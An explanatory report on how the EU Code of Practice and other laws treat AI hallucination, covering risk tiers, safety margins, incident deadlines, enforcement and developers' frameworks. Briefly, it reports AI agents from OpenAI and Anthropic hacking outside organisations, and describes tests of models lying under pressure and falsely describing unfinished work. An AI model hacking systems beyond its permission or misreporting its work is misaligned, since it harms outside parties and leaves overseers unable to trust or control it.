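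Next the developer identifies the risks, taking into account incidents and near misses with similar models and any relevant information from the AI Office. If it decides that wrong medical answers are not a systemic risk, it must still describe its identification process to the AI Office, but the Code doesn't expressly require it to give a reason for each risk it excludes. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, is stricter. A developer that adopted it would explain in its model cards, the documents companies publish with their models, why it included or excluded each risk.

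If the provider decides that the risk is systemic, it must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, and it chooses how many to write and how detailed to make them. One scenario might describe a pharmacy chain whose chatbot invents doses for a new drug, with thousands of patients asking in the first week and no pharmacist reading the answers.

The rules for evaluations are more demanding. Evaluations must use at least state-of-the-art methods, include open-ended testing, and match the model's expected use. Qualified outside evaluators must normally also test the model, unless the provider looked for them early and found none. But the Code doesn't specify a hallucination benchmark, and the final risk estimate can be a single word, such as "moderate".

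A provider can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This exemption is poorly suited to hallucination because one condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks. That makes sense for a test of hacking skill, where a lower score means less danger, but on a test of factual accuracy a lower score means more false answers. Another condition is that the new model has no known differences in propensities that would materially increase the risk. This should exclude a model that guesses more than the reference, provided the company has measured how often both models guess.

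The reference model can also be inaccurate. Any model that was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 qualifies if the provider knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. OpenAI's o4-mini, which answered more than three quarters of the SimpleQA questions incorrectly, meets the date requirement.

### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

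The provider may release the model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. For the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers. For other risks, such as harm from wrong medical answers, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. In either case, it must add a safety margin to account for uncertainty in the tests and safeguards.

Say the company decides that no more than 1% of answers about doses may contain a dangerous error. It asks the model 2,000 questions and finds 14 such errors, a rate of 0.7%, which is below the limit. But with a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.2%, so the model would fail if the company added a margin just large enough to cover sampling error. The Code requires a margin but doesn't specify its size. The company could also have set the limit at 3% if it could justify that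 to the AI Office.

If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must reduce it and repeat the assessment, or else restrict or withhold the model. The Code's examples of safety measures include cleaning the training data, filtering outputs, and training the model to refuse some requests. They don't include search, citations or expressions of uncertainty, though providers may use these too. The measures must withstand people's attempts to defeat them. For hallucination, a safeguard that fails when a worried parent phrases a question badly would be more dangerous than one that fails under deliberate attack, because patients rarely try to make a chatbot invent a dose.

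The provider then describes all this in a Model Report, which the AI Office must normally receive by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can send an interim version first and deliver the full report up to 15 business days after that deadline. It doesn't have to wait for approval before releasing the model.

The report has to justify the decision to release the model and give all relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Five samples show very little about a rare failure. If 2% of answers contain a hallucination, the chance that any of the five does is only about 10%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it probably should when the risk comes from infrequent errors. The public may see none of this, since signatories publish summaries only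 where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### After release

Signatories must keep gathering information about a model's propensities once people are using it. They choose the methods, which can include user feedback, public leaderboards and studies with outside researchers. A provider that runs its own chatbot must also monitor the model there. It sees much less of how the model behaves in another company's chatbot, such as a pharmacy's, and will depend largely on what that company and its customers report.

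Outside evaluators should get free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards and any available record of its reasoning. The provider normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This access would let researchers check whether a low hallucination rate comes from the model itself or from a filter that a customer might switch off. However, the access is tied to an identified systemic risk, so researchers studying hallucination may not benefit if the provider has left it off its list of risks.

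Serious incidents are different, because the deadlines depend on the harm and not on whether the provider had identified the risk beforehand:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

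The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved or considers it reasonably likely. If a patient dies on 1 March after taking a dose the model invented and the family informs the company on 20 March, the first report is due by 30 March. The report, which isn't an admission of wrongdoing, goes to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

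For false output, the last row of the table could be broad. The word "serious" applies to harm to health, property and the environment, but not to the infringement of fundamental-rights obligations. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so if a chatbot falsely calls someone a murderer, the company might have to report it within 15 days. If every false statement about a person counted, the AI Office would receive far more reports than it could review. The drafters probably didn't intend that, and they let companies combine similar incidents in one report, but guidance on which false statements to report would be useful.

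### Who has signed

By September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. They must still comply with the Act if they place models on the EU market, as Euronews noted when the first companies signed.

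Several companies that signed the safety chapter are small firms that are unlikely to train models near the Act's compute threshold, so the chapter may not apply to any of their models. The European Commission reports that most providers that do train such models have signed the Code and are implementing it.

### What the AI Office can enforce

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), it can demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An implementing regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*,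 sets out how the Commission evaluates models and conducts cases that may lead to a fine.

The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses a provider's practices and clarifies questions. It has also started to use its formal powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the requests it sent on 24 August, which included additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them.

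Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists cybersecurity, safety and copyright as topics. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that in October EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen named security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Neither list includes false output, though questions about monitoring could indirectly cover wrong answers.

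The first investigations are about hacking rather than hallucination. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents hacked outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, but that argument would not help the provider in the example, whose model is already answering patients.

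These priorities are understandable. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and an agent that breaks into another company is a more urgent problem than an invented reference. Complaints may eventually broaden these priorities. Any person can now report a suspected breach, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider through a separate channel, according to a Chinese news report (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). One wrong answer doesn't prove a breach, so a complainant would have to show that the provider had neglected a duty under the Act.

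### What developers' own documents cover

METR's template includes hallucination among the propensities that a developer considers when it selects risks, much as the Code does. The frameworks that the largest developers published in 2025 were narrower. They set thresholds mainly for catastrophic risks, and the companies reported false output elsewhere:

| Developer and framework | Main areas with thresholds | Where the company reports on false output |
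|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Safety tests in system cards, outside the framework's categories |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, AI research | Honesty and hallucination tests in system cards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The same weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research | Factuality benchmarks and stated limitations in model cards |
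| xAI, August 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, loss of control | Dishonesty rate in model cards |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, covers hallucinations separately from the risks in OpenAI's framework. It reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5 made 65% fewer factual errors per claim than o3, an earlier model. A bad hallucination result could have embarrassed the company, but it would not have crossed any of the framework's thresholds. Google treated hallucination more as a matter of quality, listing factuality scores beside those for mathematics and coding.

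Anthropic's 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 examines honesty in some detail, including whether the models falsely describe unfinished work. This evaluation separates honesty from knowledge, so it is closer to a safety assessment than a factuality score is.

xAI is the exception, because it turned a measure of false statements into a condition for release. Its August 2025 framework required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, the test that compares a model's answers under pressure with its neutral ones. The framework used this limit for loss of control, not misinformation. Since MASK excludes honest mistakes, a model could invent every reference it gave and still pass.

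The limit was also lenient, since it allowed a model to lie on almost half of the test items. Grok 2 would have failed, but most of the other models in the original MASK study would have passed. In its November 2025 model card for Grok 4.1, xAI reported a rate of 49% for the reasoning version. On 1,000 questions, chance can easily move such a result by 3 percentage points, so a repeat of the test might have put the model over the limit. The Code's safety margin should prevent such a narrow pass if a signatory uses the threshold to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

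It is uncertain whether xAI still applies this limit. Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least once a year after placing a model on the market, so the 2025 versions may no longer describe what any of these companies do. A numerical limit is still a good idea, because outsiders can check it. A hallucination limit would need to apply to the error rate in a specified use, such as answering medical questions with search.

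### An index without a hallucination category

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, September 2026) introduced the Systemic Risk Index, which rates 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. The index has one category for each of the Code's four specified risks and none for hallucination, so a test of truthfulness could affect a model's rating only as evidence about one of those four risks.

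The researchers reworded each item and also placed it in a simulated workplace or other setting. They then scored the models by their average response and by their worst response to each item. The worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower. This method would suit hallucination well, since a model may answer one version of a question correctly and get another wrong.

The formula for the overall score would need more care. It combines a safety score s with a measure of general capability c, both out of 100:

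score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w.

Users choose the weight w. At w = 0 only the model's behaviour counts, and as w rises, capability lowers the score more. For example, a strong model with a behaviour score s of 80 and a capability score c of 65 gets 80 at w = 0 and about 53 at w = 0.5. A weak model with s = 60 and c = 20 gets 60 and about 69, so it looks safer at the higher weight. Penalising capability is reasonable for help with weapons, where skill makes bad behaviour more dangerous. For hallucination, it would penalise models for the knowledge that reduces their errors, and would make sense only if the harm from people trusting more capable models more outweighed the benefit of fewer errors.

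Emmerson and colleagues don't present the index as a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance. But in their survey, only 10 of 21 users agreed that they understood what the score does not represent. Some readers may therefore take a good grade as a sign that a model's answers are reliable.

### Other laws on false output

Several other laws reach false answers without asking whether the risk is systemic. They differ in who has to act and when:

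| Law | Who must act | What triggers the duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | The company that decides why and how to process personal data | Inaccurate data about an identifiable person |
| AI Act, Article 15 | The provider of a high-risk AI system | Placing such a system on the market, once the postponed rules apply |
| Defamation law | Whoever the court holds responsible for the statement | A false statement that harms someone's reputation, with further conditions in each country |
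| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China | Offering the service |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 | Companies that deal with consumers | An unfair or deceptive practice |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI under this rule, saying that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had replied that it could block information about the person but not correct it. In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, for the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had described as a child murderer. ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story by then, but noyb argued that the false data might remain in the model.

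One question in the complaints is whether a company can meet the accuracy requirement by suppressing an output or has to change the model. European data protection authorities gave a partial answer in a joint report on ChatGPT in May 2024. They welcomed warnings that its answers may be wrong, but found that warnings alone don't meet the requirement. This standard is stricter than anything in the Code, but it protects only people about whom a model makes false claims, and not, for example, a patient who receives an invented dose.

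Article 15 of the AI Act could help that patient, because it requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and their providers to state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. The provider here is the company that supplies the medical tool, which may not be the developer of the underlying model. Lawmakers have postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be their single contact point, according to 高.

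Courts have reached different results in defamation cases against developers. In May 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a case brought by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it, and the court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings about errors. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg issued an injunction against xAI after Grok falsely claimed that the campaign group Campact received public money. The court treated the statement as xAI's own. The facts also differed, since Grok had posted its claim publicly on X, while ChatGPT had given its answer to one journalist. A disclaimer may therefore not protect developers everywhere.

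China addresses accuracy most directly. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to take effective steps to make generated content more accurate and reliable. An earlier draft would have required the content itself to be true and accurate. The final text is more realistic because a provider can comply even if its model makes some mistakes. A court in Hangzhou took a similar approach in a case reported in January 2026. A chatbot had given a user false information about a university, along with a promise of compensation if the information was wrong. The court rejected the user's claim, finding that the company was not bound by the promise and had taken reasonable care.

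The United States has no general federal rule requiring chatbots to be accurate. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, including false claims about how accurate a product is. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when testing had found 53%, and in 2026 it opened inquiries into AI developers. States can also act against such claims under their own laws. In 2024 the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, which had told hospitals that its medical software produced less than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000 outputs. The attorney general considered that figure probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculates any such rate it advertises.
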